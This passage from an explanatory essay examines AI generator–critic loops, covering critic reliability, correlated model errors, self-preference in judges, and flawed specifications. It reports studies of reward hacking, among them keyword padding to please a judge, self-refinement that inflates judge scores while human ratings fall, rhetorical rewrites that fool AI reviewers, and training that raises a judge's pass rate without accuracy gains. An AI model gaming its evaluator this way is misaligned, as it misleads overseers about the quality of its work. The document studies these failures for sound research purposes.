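In the hard task, $p = 0.1$ in every round. If feedback instead raises the chance of a correct draft to 0.3 in the second round, 0.5 in the third and 0.7 from the fourth onwards, 89% of the same critic's approvals are right, instead of 61%, and the average number of rounds falls from 8.7 to 3.4. Correct drafts arrive sooner, so the critic reviews fewer faulty ones that it could wrongly accept.

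How much feedback raises $p$ in practice depends on the fault. In *AppliedScientist*, Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had an agent revise 30 machine-learning papers, 25 of them rejected by a conference and 5 borderline. In each of five rounds, the agent could change the code, run new experiments and rewrite the text. An AI reviewer with no memory of earlier versions then reviewed the paper. The papers improved more with these reviews than when the agent received the same general instruction every round. A second AI reviewer, whose comments the agent never saw, also gave higher scores to later versions. The agent resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing experiments, but only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the idea.

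For short programs the gains are less certain. According to the review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), when repairing a program and writing new ones from scratch produce the same number of programs, repair is often only slightly better and sometimes no better. The main limit on repair is the quality of the feedback.

A constant $p$ therefore fits best when the generator starts afresh each time or receives only vague comments. A rising $p$ fits when the comments are specific and the generator can repair the faults they describe. The persistent-misreading calculation fits when the request is ambiguous or both agents lack the same knowledge. All three situations can arise in a single loop on different tasks, and the loop's overall success rate will not show which situation applied to which task.

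### A test on logic programs

Ishay and Lee (2026), in *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, report enough figures to test the simple formula. Their system, LLM+ASP, solves puzzles and reasoning problems by writing programs in answer set programming, a language for stating rules and exceptions. It works like this:

1. A language model translates the problem into a program.
2. A solver runs the program and returns a solution, an error message or a report that no solution exists.
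3. The same model reads the output and either passes the solution or rewrites the program.
4. The loop repeats until the model passes a solution or reaches the limit on revisions.

The same model is therefore both generator and critic, with the solver's output as extra evidence. Across seven problem sets and five models, average accuracy rose from 54.6% without revisions to 78.0% with them.

| Model | Accuracy without revisions | Accuracy with revisions | Average revisions | Approved answers that were wrong |
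|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.7% | 93.9% | 0.45 | 5.1% (50 of 989) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.1% | 86.9% | 0.86 | 8.8% (86 of 982) |
| o4-mini | 36.6% | 82.3% | 1.96 | 12.4% (119 of 958) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56.3% | 81.9% | 2.2 | 13.9% (130 of 938) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 31.5% | 45.0% | 5.43 | 37.3% (249 of 667) |

Ishay and Lee call the last column the false-accept rate, but its denominator is the number of approved answers, so in the notation used here it is $1 - V$, not $b$. DeepSeek-V3 approved the fewest answers, yet more than a third of those were wrong.

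The formula matches the broad pattern. Approvals were most reliable from the model with the best first drafts and least reliable from the model with the worst. But o4-mini does not fit the pattern, because its first drafts were right far less often than DeepSeek-R1's, yet its approvals were slightly more reliable.

The problem is the assumption that $p$ is constant. On one set of 100 logic grid puzzles, o4-mini's first program was right 39% of the time, and the model averaged 0.9 revisions, or 1.9 programs, per puzzle. If every program had the same 39% chance of being right, there would have been $1.9 \times 0.39 = 0.74$ correct programs per puzzle. Even with a perfect critic, the loop could then have solved at most 74% of the puzzles, and unequal difficulty would lower that limit further. It solved 95%, so the later programs must have been better than the first ones.

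The error counts help explain why. Without revisions, 59% of the four reasoning models' failures on two sets of logic grid puzzles and one of unusual Sudokus were programs that did not compile. The generator can use an error message to work out roughly what to repair, so $p$ can rise quickly.

Revision made two models less accurate on one set of problems, in which they had to decide whether a conclusion held in at least one consistent reading of the rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 97.5% of these right without revisions and 93.8% with them, and DeepSeek-V3 fell from 71.0% to 55.3%. The loop must have replaced some right answers with wrong ones.

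### Why revision leaves the errors that the critic overlooks

The same counts show which errors survive a loop. These are the failures of the four reasoning models on the three sets of puzzles:

| Final program | Without revisions | With revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Does not compile | 360 | 18 |
| Runs out of time | 17 | 9 |
| Reports that no solution exists | 116 | 104 |
| Returns a wrong solution | 117 | 127 |

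Revision removed almost all the errors that the solver reports. The number of programs that ran and returned a wrong solution rose slightly, and their share of all failures went from 19% to 49%. Ishay and Lee suggest that syntax errors had been hiding some of these faults, since a program that doesn't compile can't return a wrong solution until it is repaired.

A small example shows how this happens with any fixed critic. Suppose 30% of first drafts contain a fault that the critic always reports, and 10% contain a different fault that it never reports, independently of the first. Then 37% of first drafts are faulty, and the critic accepts 19% of those. If the generator then repairs every fault that the critic reports, only 10% of drafts are still faulty, but the critic accepts all of the faulty ones. Its false acceptance rate has risen from 19% to 100%, although the critic has not changed.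 A false acceptance rate measured on first drafts can therefore be far too low for the drafts that come out of a loop.

The problem gets worse if revision also adds faults that the critic misses. The loop rewards the generator for changing whatever the critic complains about, but not for preserving qualities the critic doesn't check. It also accepts a change that satisfies the critic without fixing the problem as readily as a real repair. Even if no agent intends this, when the generator tries enough changes and the loop keeps those that score well, some will score well because of the critic's mistakes.

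*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an optimiser that rewrote another model's prompt to improve that model's scores. The judge gave a lot of weight to certain keywords in the model's explanations. The optimiser changed the prompt so that every explanation began with a standard paragraph full of those keywords, which raised the score without adding meaning. The developers had tuned the judge to agree with human labels 80% of the time on 15 software directories, but it agreed only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories.

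*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows theoretically that, for a broad class of methods that pick the highest-scoring of many samples, true quality first rises and then falls as the selection gets stronger. A little selection mostly removes bad work, but very strong selection increasingly favours work that the scorer overrates.

### Scores that rise while quality does not

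Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, tested whether this happens in an ordinary revision loop. They had a model revise each of 23 human-written college application essays five times. A judge, the same model with a different prompt, scored every version from 1 to 10 and wrote comments for the next revision. Separately, human raters with a humanities background scored the essays by the same criteria. Three people rated each version, and no rater saw two versions of the same essay.

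With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores, but the judge scored the revised essays much higher than the human raters did. In the last round, the judge's scores stayed high while the human scores fell. The judge's scores and the human scores both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. For depth, detail and style, the human scores levelled off after one revision or got worse.

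Sharing context with the author seems to have affected the judge's scores. A second copy of GPT-3.5, which read each essay without the earlier conversation, gave scores close to the human ones. When the author and the judge saw different numbers of earlier versions, the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was no longer statistically significant. GPT-4 showed a weaker effect, and the human scores for its essays rose again towards the end.

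These results come from old models and only 23 essays, but newer models can also raise a reviewer's score by changing the wording. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had models rewrite 60 conference papers once each, using an AI review of each paper. They tried four prompts, two rewriting models and three reviewing models, including GPT-5.4. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. The rewriters ran no experiments and mostly changed the style, adding words such as "robust" and "suggests". Many of the more substantial edits were interpretations that the results did not support. People did not rate the papers before and after, so some of the gain could reflect clearer writing.

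Gains shrink with each round of rewriting. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026), rhetorical rewrites by Claude Opus 4.8 raised the average score by 0.29 points after one round and 0.41 after two, and a third round added little. Rewrites by GPT-5.5 raised it by only 0.08 after three rounds.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) uses tasks with a definite answer, which avoids the problem of human taste. The small model Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems, then judged them without running them. With one program per problem, the judge's pass rate was 20 percentage points above the true rate. When the judge picked one of the 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share of chosen programs that passed the hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%. A larger judge from the same family reduced the gap to 38 points.

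Training on a judge's verdicts has a similar effect. Zhou trained a model to give answers to school mathematics problems that its own judge would accept. The instructions suppressed the model's reasoning and kept its accuracy low. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose slightly and the pass rate hardly changed relative to accuracy.

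The quantities in the approval formula also limit how large this gap can get. The critic's pass rate exceeds the true accuracy by

$$(1-p)b - p(1-a),$$

which can never be more than $1-p$. A generator that is right 90% of the time can therefore inflate its critic's pass rate by at most 10 points, while one that is right 20% of the time has room for 80. Zhou's results follow this pattern. When the models could reason normally and got most problems right, the gap after training was only about 9 to 13 points.

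Human and model ratings sometimes agree. In *LLM Review* (2026), where agents revised creative writing after blind peer review, human scores differed from the model judge's by less than 0.02 points on average, on a five-point scale. The judge apparently scored the finished stories and did not write the feedback, so the writers had less chance to adapt to its preferences. People can also dislike revisions that contain no errors. In *Writing as a testbed for open ended agents* (2025), raters followed documents through ten rounds of edits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the most correct edits, but it inserted so much text that the meaning drifted and its ratings fell.

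## What makes a critic independent

The approval formula treats the critic's mistakes as independent of the generator's. Two events are independent if learning that one happened does not change the chance of the other. An independent critic is therefore no worse at catching the generator's mistakes than at catching equally difficult mistakes by anyone else. Running the critic as a separate agent does not guarantee independence, because the two agents can still share a model, a misleading document or a tendency to read "over 50 euros" as "50 euros or more".

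### Five ways to differ

A developer can give the critic a different conversation history, underlying model, role or set of information, or give it access to external checks. Each change can remove some shared errors but leaves others:

| What differs | Shared errors it can remove | Shared errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | errors that the critic accepts because it has read the generator's arguments for them | errors the same model would make again from a fresh start |
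| Underlying model | errors that come from one model's training | errors that most models make, and misreadings that the wording invites |
| Instructions and role | errors that neither agent was looking for | gaps in the model's knowledge |
| Information received | errors in a document that both agents relied on, such as a specification without the member rule | misreadings of the request itself |
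| External checks | errors that a test, compiler or rule exposes | errors in the test or rule, and anything it does not cover |

None of these changes corrects a request that is itself wrong.

A generator may argue in its conversation that shops usually include the threshold amount in a free-shipping offer. A critic in a fresh session never sees that argument, but if it runs on the same model, it may reach the same reading on its own. This may be why the evidence on fresh sessions is mixed. The essay judge tested by Pan and colleagues gave scores closer to human scores when it did not share the author's conversation, but Song's reviewers did not do detectably better in a fresh session.

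A new role can also change a model's judgement without making it more reliable. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked each of ten models to produce something that met a criterion, then asked the same model whether the result met it. In one test, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, then had to answer it. The models averaged 0.40 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

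In a medical test of ten models, those that agreed with themselves more often also reproduced more of the mistakes that physicians had confirmed. This correlation does not show that consistency causes mistakes, but it does suggest that a model's approval of its own work is weak evidence that the work is right.

### Do models favour their own work?

Many developers avoid using one model as both generator and critic because they expect it to be lenient with itself. According to *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), Panickssery and colleagues showed in 2024 that leading models could recognise their own outputs and favoured them, and that better recognition was associated with a stronger preference.

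A model can also choose its own wrong answer simply because it cannot identify the better of two answers, which may happen when it could not solve the problem itself. Even a judge that picked at random would choose its own answer half the time.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated the two explanations by repeating four earlier experiments with a control. Whenever a judge's own answer was worse than the competing answer, they replaced it with another model's answer that was also worse, and measured how much the judge's preference changed. About 90% of the apparent self-preference also occurred in the control, where neither answer was the judge's own.

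The remaining bias varied widely between models. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average 62% chance of winning the comparison, 19 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Llama-3.2-3B rated its own wrong answers lower than those of other models. Larger models tended to show more self-preference, and asking the judge to reason first did not reliably reduce it.

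These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and their judges compared two answers, whereas most critics in a loop examine a single draft. Still, the results suggest that much of the problem is missing knowledge rather than favouritism. Using a different model as the critic helps with missing knowledge only if that model has knowledge the first one lacks.

Removing the author's name from the work is an easy precaution against bias. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labeling work as the judge's own or another's can bias the verdict in either direction.

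### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Software engineers had a similar argument in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. The method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a Pascal program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss it. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that a shared set would not filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs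 on a million random cases and compared their outputs with those of a reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But in 1,255 cases, two or more programs failed on the same input. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts the expected number at 127 if the failures had been independent, based on the individual failure rates. In two cases, eight programs failed together.

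In Knight and Leveson's experiment, about half of the faults involved two or more programs. The programs had to determine, for example, whether three points lie on a straight line. One way is to measure the angle at one of the points, which is 0 or 180 degrees if the points are on a line. More than one programmer made the same mistake of checking for only one of those values, though they had no contact with each other. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which they had already corrected after an earlier experiment.

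The result started a long dispute with Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of the method, and several of his former students. They objected that the programs were small, that students had written them without a prescribed development process, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. In UCLA's own experiment with six programs, the team removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of them was identical.

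In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA team had counted identical faults but never tested whether failures were independent. Different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson also cited a NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities, which had included one of the critics, John Kelly, and had also rejected independence.

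The critics were right that none of this makes N-version programming useless, but Knight and Leveson had not claimed that it did. In their data, a majority vote among three programs cut the average failure rate from 0.0007 to 0.00004. The voting systems still failed roughly 35 times as often as they would have if the programs had failed independently, which would have given a rate of about 0.000001.

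Testing may not be able to settle the dispute for systems that must almost never fail. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at that level of reliability.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI, using the original specification and 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the acceptance tests, and 27 of those never failed in a million cases. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, whereas 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently.

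Most of the shared failures came from the check for whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. The mistake appeared in programs in all three languages and from agents built by different companies. The choice of agent did matter, because none of the programs by OpenAI's Codex that passed the acceptance tests ever failed.

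Voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. More than half of the original failures came from one very poor program, which two good programs can outvote. But the worst groups of three still failed 419 times, apparently because at least two of their programs had the circle mistake.

### The case for a second model

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that AI agents should replace mandatory human review of code. To reduce the risk of missed defects, Monperrus proposes requiring several independent reviewing agents, possibly on different models, to all agree before a change goes through. He acknowledges that a model family may have the same blind spots when it writes code and when it reviews it.

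The case for using a second model as critic depends on three premises:

1. Different models make different mistakes.
2. The second model is capable enough to recognise the first one's mistakes.
3. The extra errors it catches outweigh its extra false alarms.

### Different models, similar mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested the first premise on three datasets. Two came from public leaderboards. In one, 349 models answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and in the other, 71 models answered 14,042. In the third dataset, 20 models rated how well the résumé matched the job description in each of 1,800 pairs.

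When both models in a pair answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the larger leaderboard, averaged over all pairs, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the smaller leaderboard, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33%. Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, but those tempting answers can mislead a generator and a critic together.

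Suppose a critic solves each problem itself, accepts a draft only if the answers match, and is wrong on half of the questions that the generator gets wrong. If the two give the same answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, the critic accepts 30% of the generator's wrong answers. If both instead chose at random among three wrong options in those cases, the critic would accept 17%.

On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer raised two models' agreement on errors by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. Models from one company probably share training data and methods, and one is sometimes built from another. Two Llama models, one of which is apparently the other extended to read images, agreed on 97% of the questions they both got wrong.

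More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. On the smaller leaderboard, when both models in a pair were wrong, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average gave the same wrong answer about 13 percentage points more often than two average models did. Sharing a developer added only 2 points. Kim and colleagues do not establish why accuracy has this effect. One likely reason is that good models get the easy questions right, so their remaining errors are mostly on questions with a very tempting wrong answer. Mistakes in the answer key could also contribute, because two models that both give the correct answer would then count as sharing an error.

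Using a critic from a different model family still seems to help. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 open models solve problems from nine benchmarks, then check their own answers, those of other models in their family and those of models from other families. They measured the benefit as $V - p$ in the notation used earlier, the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. The benefit was largest when the solver and checker came from different families and smallest when a model checked its own answers.

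Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Among pairs from different families, a checker accepted more wrong answers when its own solutions were more similar to the other model's. A checker's independence therefore depends more on how differently the two models work than on who developed them.

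Part of the contrast arises because the benefit can never exceed $1 - p$. A strong model therefore has little to gain from any check on its own answers, but its checks can help weaker models a lot. Strong models may also do much of the checking while they solve the problem. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of the answers by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

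### How capable the second model must be

A critic from another model family is of little use if it cannot follow the work. Kim and colleagues illustrated this by using one model's answers as the key for grading other models. This overrated models weaker than the one that supplied the key, especially those from the same company. It underrated stronger models because their right answers were marked wrong wherever the key was mistaken. In a refinement loop, a critic making such mistakes would reject correct work.

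How much ability the critic needs depends on the task. A Sudoku solution is much easier to check than to find. A critic checking a claim about chemistry needs much the same knowledge as the model that made it, unless it can look the answer up. In tests by Lu and colleagues, checking helped most with mathematics and logic puzzles and less with questions that depend on factual knowledge.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, found that a small model can sometimes help detect errors by another model of the same size. They used a second model to calculate how improbable the words in the first model's answer were. On MMLU, a wrong answer was rated more improbable than a right one 73% of the time, counting ties as half. Using the first model's own uncertainty instead gave 59%, and guessing would give 50%.

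On these questions, a second model much more capable than the first did not give a better signal. The most impressive result for equal-sized models was 90%, with Qwen-7B checking OLMo-7B. These two models were not equally capable, though, since Qwen answered 72% of the questions correctly and OLMo only 56%. On open trivia questions, a stronger second model helped, but the first model's own uncertainty was often just as good a signal.

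In their main test, Gorbett and Jana used a second model's word probabilities and didn't ask it for a verdict. When they did ask it directly whether an answer was correct, its replies were much less informative than those probabilities. A critic's written verdict may therefore miss errors that the model's word probabilities could help detect.

A critic needs enough ability to understand the generator's work, but more capable models tend to make mistakes that are more alike. A team therefore has to test the particular generator and critic together on its own kind of task rather than rely on a leaderboard.

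### Extra detections and extra false alarms

Suppose a team keeps its first critic and adds a second on another model, and both must approve a draft. Let $a_2$ be the chance that the second critic accepts a correct draft that the first has accepted, and $b_2$ the chance that it accepts a faulty one that the first has accepted. The odds that an approved draft is correct are then

$$\frac{V}{1-V} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{a}{b} \cdot \frac{a_2}{b_2}.$$

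The second critic makes approvals more reliable only if $a_2$ is greater than $b_2$. Take the earlier hard task, where 10% of drafts are correct and the first critic accepts 70% of correct drafts and 5% of faulty ones. Let the second critic also accept 70% of the correct drafts it sees. The result depends on how many of the first critic's misses it shares:

| Second critic | Approvals that are right | Average rounds without a limit |
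|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 8.7 |
| Misses every fault that the first missed | 52% | 10.6 |
| Misses half of them | 69% | 14.0 |
| Misses 5% of them, as an independent critic would | 96% | 19.5 |

A second critic with the same blind spots makes approvals less reliable, because it rejects correct drafts without catching any more faulty ones. An independent second critic makes approvals far more reliable but more than doubles the number of rounds. The increase is much smaller on easy tasks, where most drafts are already correct.

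Most studies do not report how often a second critic rejects the incorrect drafts that the first critic approved, or how often it rejects the correct ones. In Song's comparison, a mixed pair of reviewers found more planted errors than two sessions of the same model, but every artifact contained errors, so the test could not measure how many correct drafts the pair would reject. A team can measure both rates by collecting drafts that its first critic approved, determining which are correct, and running the second critic on them.

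### What to hide from the critic

A critic should not see everything the generator has written, since a confident explanation may persuade it to accept a mistake. But the critic needs the request to check whether the work matches it.

The generator's reasoning can also help the critic. If its notes include "I assume that 'over 50' includes 50", a critic that has seen the request can spot the misreading at once. Without the notes, the critic has to notice a single wrong character in the program.

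Giving the critic the information in stages removes much of this conflict. The critic could first use only the request to draw up the checklist of requirements and test orders described earlier. It could then compare the checklist with the program, and read the generator's explanation only if something doesn't match. By then it will already have interpreted the request, so the explanation should influence it less. The critic may still misread the request, but the generator's explanation won't have caused the mistake.

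### Tests that repeat the program's mistake

Tests are external checks, but somebody has to decide the expected result of each one. If the model that wrote the shipping program reads "over 50" as "50 or more", it may also write a test that requires free shipping on an order of exactly 50 euros. The program will pass that test, and correcting the error later would make it fail.

*Coding Triangle* (2025) measured how misleading a model's own tests can be. When a model wrote both the inputs and the expected outputs, its programs passed up to 40% more often than on the benchmark's real tests. When the model wrote only the inputs and a correct program supplied the outputs, the difference was at most 5%. Poor coverage explains some of the problem, but wrong expected outputs seem to matter much more. Some programs passed all of the model's own tests on problems the model had failed to solve at all,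 though the tests did catch some errors.

A test writer that is shown a faulty program catches fewer faults. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites an earlier study in which tests written from faulty code detected about 14% of faults, down from 25%. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), models wrote more tests that confirmed the bug when they saw the buggy program than when they saw the corrected version. Only about 3% of the tests written from buggy code exposed the bug. Reasoning models confirmed the bug more often, perhaps because they worked out more carefully what the program did.

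The obvious remedy is to hide the program from the model while it decides on the expected results. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) keeps the inputs from existing tests but has a model write new expected results from the task description. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) had five models write checks for ten real bugs in a Java library, using plain-language requirements and without seeing the code. The checks agreed with the requirements more often than with the program. However, the researchers had written each requirement from the difference between the buggy and the corrected code, so it described exactly the behaviour that mattered, which ordinary requests rarely do.

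Tests written from the description can also be wrong. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) examined 100 invalid tests written by models. The most common fault, found in 28 of them, was expecting behaviour that was not in the specification, and another 15 got the described logic wrong. Its method discards such tests by comparing them with programs that a model generates separately. This should remove many one-off mistakes, but if a test wrongly expects free shipping at exactly 50 euros and the programs make the same mistake, the test is kept.

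Knight and Leveson suspected that mistakes common among programmers would also be common among testers, and they cite a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures. For the shipping program, the best source of an independent expected result is the shop owner, who can say what an order of exactly 50 euros should cost.

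## When the request or the specification is wrong

An artifact can match its reference perfectly and still be useless if the reference is wrong. The reference may be the user's request, a specification an agent derived from that request, or a formal statement that a proof checker reads.

### Four faults in a reference

A contradictory request contains requirements that cannot all be met. Suppose the shop owner writes that orders over 50 euros ship free, then gives an example in which shipping a 60-euro order costs the customer 5 euros. No program can satisfy both the rule and the example. A critic can notice the contradiction from the text alone, but only the owner knows which part is wrong.

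An incomplete request leaves out something that affects the result, as the shop owner's request left out discounts. A critic can notice the gap only if it knows that shops give discounts.

Some requests have several readings. "Members pay half" could mean half the shipping charge or half the price of the goods. The rest of the sentence is about shipping, which makes the first reading much more likely, but context does not always help this much.

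A specification is too weak if useless solutions satisfy it. Suppose an agent condenses a shop owner's request to "orders over 50 euros must ship free". A program that never charges anyone for shipping meets this specification. A critic can find this error by looking for the simplest program that would pass, and it needs to know very little about shops to see that the owner would not want that program.

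| Fault | What the text alone can reveal | What domain knowledge adds | What only the user can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | that two demands clash | sometimes, which one looks like a slip | which one to keep |
| Missing information | rarely anything | that there is a gap, and the usual way to fill it | what this user wants |
| Several readings | that the wording is ambiguous, if it is obvious | which readings make sense | which one the user meant |
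| Too weak | a trivial solution that passes | that this solution is useless | how much more the user expects |

### Gemini and the Erdős problems

In mathematics, experts can judge separately whether a proof is correct and whether it answers the intended question. Thomas Bloom's website collects the many unsolved problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left in his papers. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind ran an agent called Aletheia on the 700 problems that the site listed as open in December 2025. Aletheia is built on the model Gemini Deep Think and includes a verifier that acts as the critic, judging solutions written in ordinary mathematical prose.

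The verifier passed 212 answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians were able to mark 200 of them definitely right or wrong:

| Mathematicians' judgement | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but only under an unintended reading | 50 | 25% |
| Correct, and an answer to the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

More than two thirds of the answers that the verifier passed were mathematically wrong. The mathematicians graded only answers it had passed, so these counts do not give its false acceptance rate. A perfect judge of proofs would have rejected all 137 flawed answers, but 50 of the remaining 63 (79%) would still have answered the wrong question. Newer models probably write far fewer flawed proofs, but that would not help much with those 50 answers, because their proofs were already correct.

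Feng and colleagues traced most of the misreadings to technical terms that have more than one accepted meaning. Bloom's website explains which meaning it uses, but nobody had given Aletheia those explanations. Adding them to the input of both the generator and the verifier would have taken almost no effort.

In other cases the problem itself contained an error, introduced either by the website or by Erdős. Problem 75, the most instructive case, concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. The chromatic number of a graph is the fewest colours needed to colour its points so that no two joined points share a colour. Erdős wanted a graph whose chromatic number is $\aleph_1$, the smallest uncountable infinity, and in which every finite part contains many points with no lines between them. The intended problem also requires the graph to have only $\aleph_1$ points,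 but Erdős omitted that condition in a 1995 paper, and the website copied his wording accurately.

Aletheia solved the problem as written. Another Google model solved a stronger version using a graph with more than $\aleph_1$ points, which the missing condition would have ruled out. The flawed statement does not contradict itself and its solution is not trivial, so a critic given only that statement had no sign of the error. Erdős had stated the problem correctly in two other papers, and a critic that searched his work could have found the difference. The team learned of the error by consulting outside experts.

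The longest and most laborious step of the project, harder than checking the proofs, was finding out whether each correct solution was already in the literature and whether it addressed the intended problem. Feng and colleagues point out that formal verification would not have helped with either task.

### Why flawed statements get solved first

Fifty of the 63 correct answers (79%) missed the intended problem. The share of unclear problems on the website may be lower, because a missing condition or a wrong definition often makes a problem easier, so a solver solves a larger share of the flawed statements than of the sound ones. *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark of conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, likewise notes that some of its formal statements probably misstate the conjecture and that those are likely to be easier to resolve.

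Let $w$ be the share of statements that are flawed, $s_f$ the chance of solving a flawed one, and $s_g$ the chance of solving a good one. The share of solved statements that are flawed is

$$\frac{w\,s_f}{w\,s_f + (1-w)\,s_g}.$$

Suppose 5% of the statements are flawed, and a solver resolves 80% of the flawed statements but only 5% of the good ones. Then 46% of its solutions are for flawed statements. If a better solver resolves half of the good statements and the same 80% of the flawed ones, that share falls to 8%, because it produces ten times as many useful solutions and the same number of useless ones.

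A refinement loop may strengthen this effect. If a generator keeps failing at the intended task, it may switch to a reading of the request that makes the task easy, and if the request is ambiguous, the critic cannot show that this reading is wrong. When a solution appears suddenly after many failures, it is therefore worth rechecking the request as well as the solution.

### What a proof checker leaves open

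Lean is a programming language for mathematics in which a small program, the kernel, checks every step of a proof. This is about as reliable as an external check can be. But the kernel checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement, and somebody has to decide whether that statement means what the user intended.

A proof checker does not reject contradictory assumptions. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a theorem whose assumptions can never all be true has a valid proof whatever its conclusion. Similarly, if a program's specification covers only orders that are above and below 50 euros at the same time, every function meets it.

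*An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models change the meaning of a formal specification. VeriFast checks C programs against contracts. A contract has a precondition, which must hold when a function starts, and a postcondition, which must hold when it finishes. The models received 303 functions with a description of what each should do, and had to add everything VeriFast needed to verify them. People then read the results.

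The pre- and postconditions failed to preserve the intended behaviour in about 8% of cases, and the models changed the behaviour of the C code itself in 9%. The 8% may be too low for contracts that a model writes from scratch, because some of the inputs already had a contract in VeriFast's own language and the model only had to leave it unchanged.

VeriFast verified 31.4% of the functions, but the two averages don't show how many of those had a changed contract. The share could be anywhere from none to about a quarter ($8/31.4$). Weakening a contract makes it easier to verify, so there is reason to expect more than a few. Fan and colleagues repaired 50 of the functions that had failed and attributed 94% of the errors to poor knowledge of this type of verifier, including its syntax. VeriFast reports an error in such cases, but a contract whose meaning has changed may pass without one.

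A contract can also be correct but too weak to rule out a wrong implementation. To explain how VeriFast works, Fan and colleagues use a function that adds a value to the end of a linked list. Its contract requires a list without cycles before the call and guarantees one afterward. Verifying the function takes 34 lines of annotations for 16 lines of code. Yet the contract does not mention the value, so a function that returned the original list unchanged would satisfy it. A test that adds 7 and checks for 7 at the end would catch that function.

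### How two very large proofs checked their statements

In August 2026, a team of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ for any $n$ greater than 2. The proof contains about 29,500 intermediate theorems. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, humans wrote the one-line goal and no other mathematics. The agents wrote all the intermediate statements, reviewed each other's work on them, and proved them.

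The final statement got the strictest check. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that a program called comparator confirmed that this statement matches the theorem's statement in Mathlib, Lean's community library. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate project to formalise the theorem at Imperial College London, writes in *FLT* (2026), on the blog Xena, that he also compiled the proof and ran comparator on it. The check is convincing because the statement involves only whole numbers, addition and powers, so anyone who can read a little Lean can confirm that it means what it should.

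Mistakes in the many intermediate statements waste time but cannot make the final theorem wrong, as long as the kernel checks the whole chain. The agents cannot prove a false statement, and one that is too weak will not be enough to prove the theorem that depends on it. During the run, the agents' platform checked each proof separately, so Anthropic's recheck also had to confirm that every proof matched its listed statement and that no theorem depended on itself.

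To save time, other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. They caught several false statements early. On the ninth day they found and corrected one, and less than three hours later the agents had proved the whole branch it belonged to. The reviewers also made mistakes. On the last morning, one agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about.

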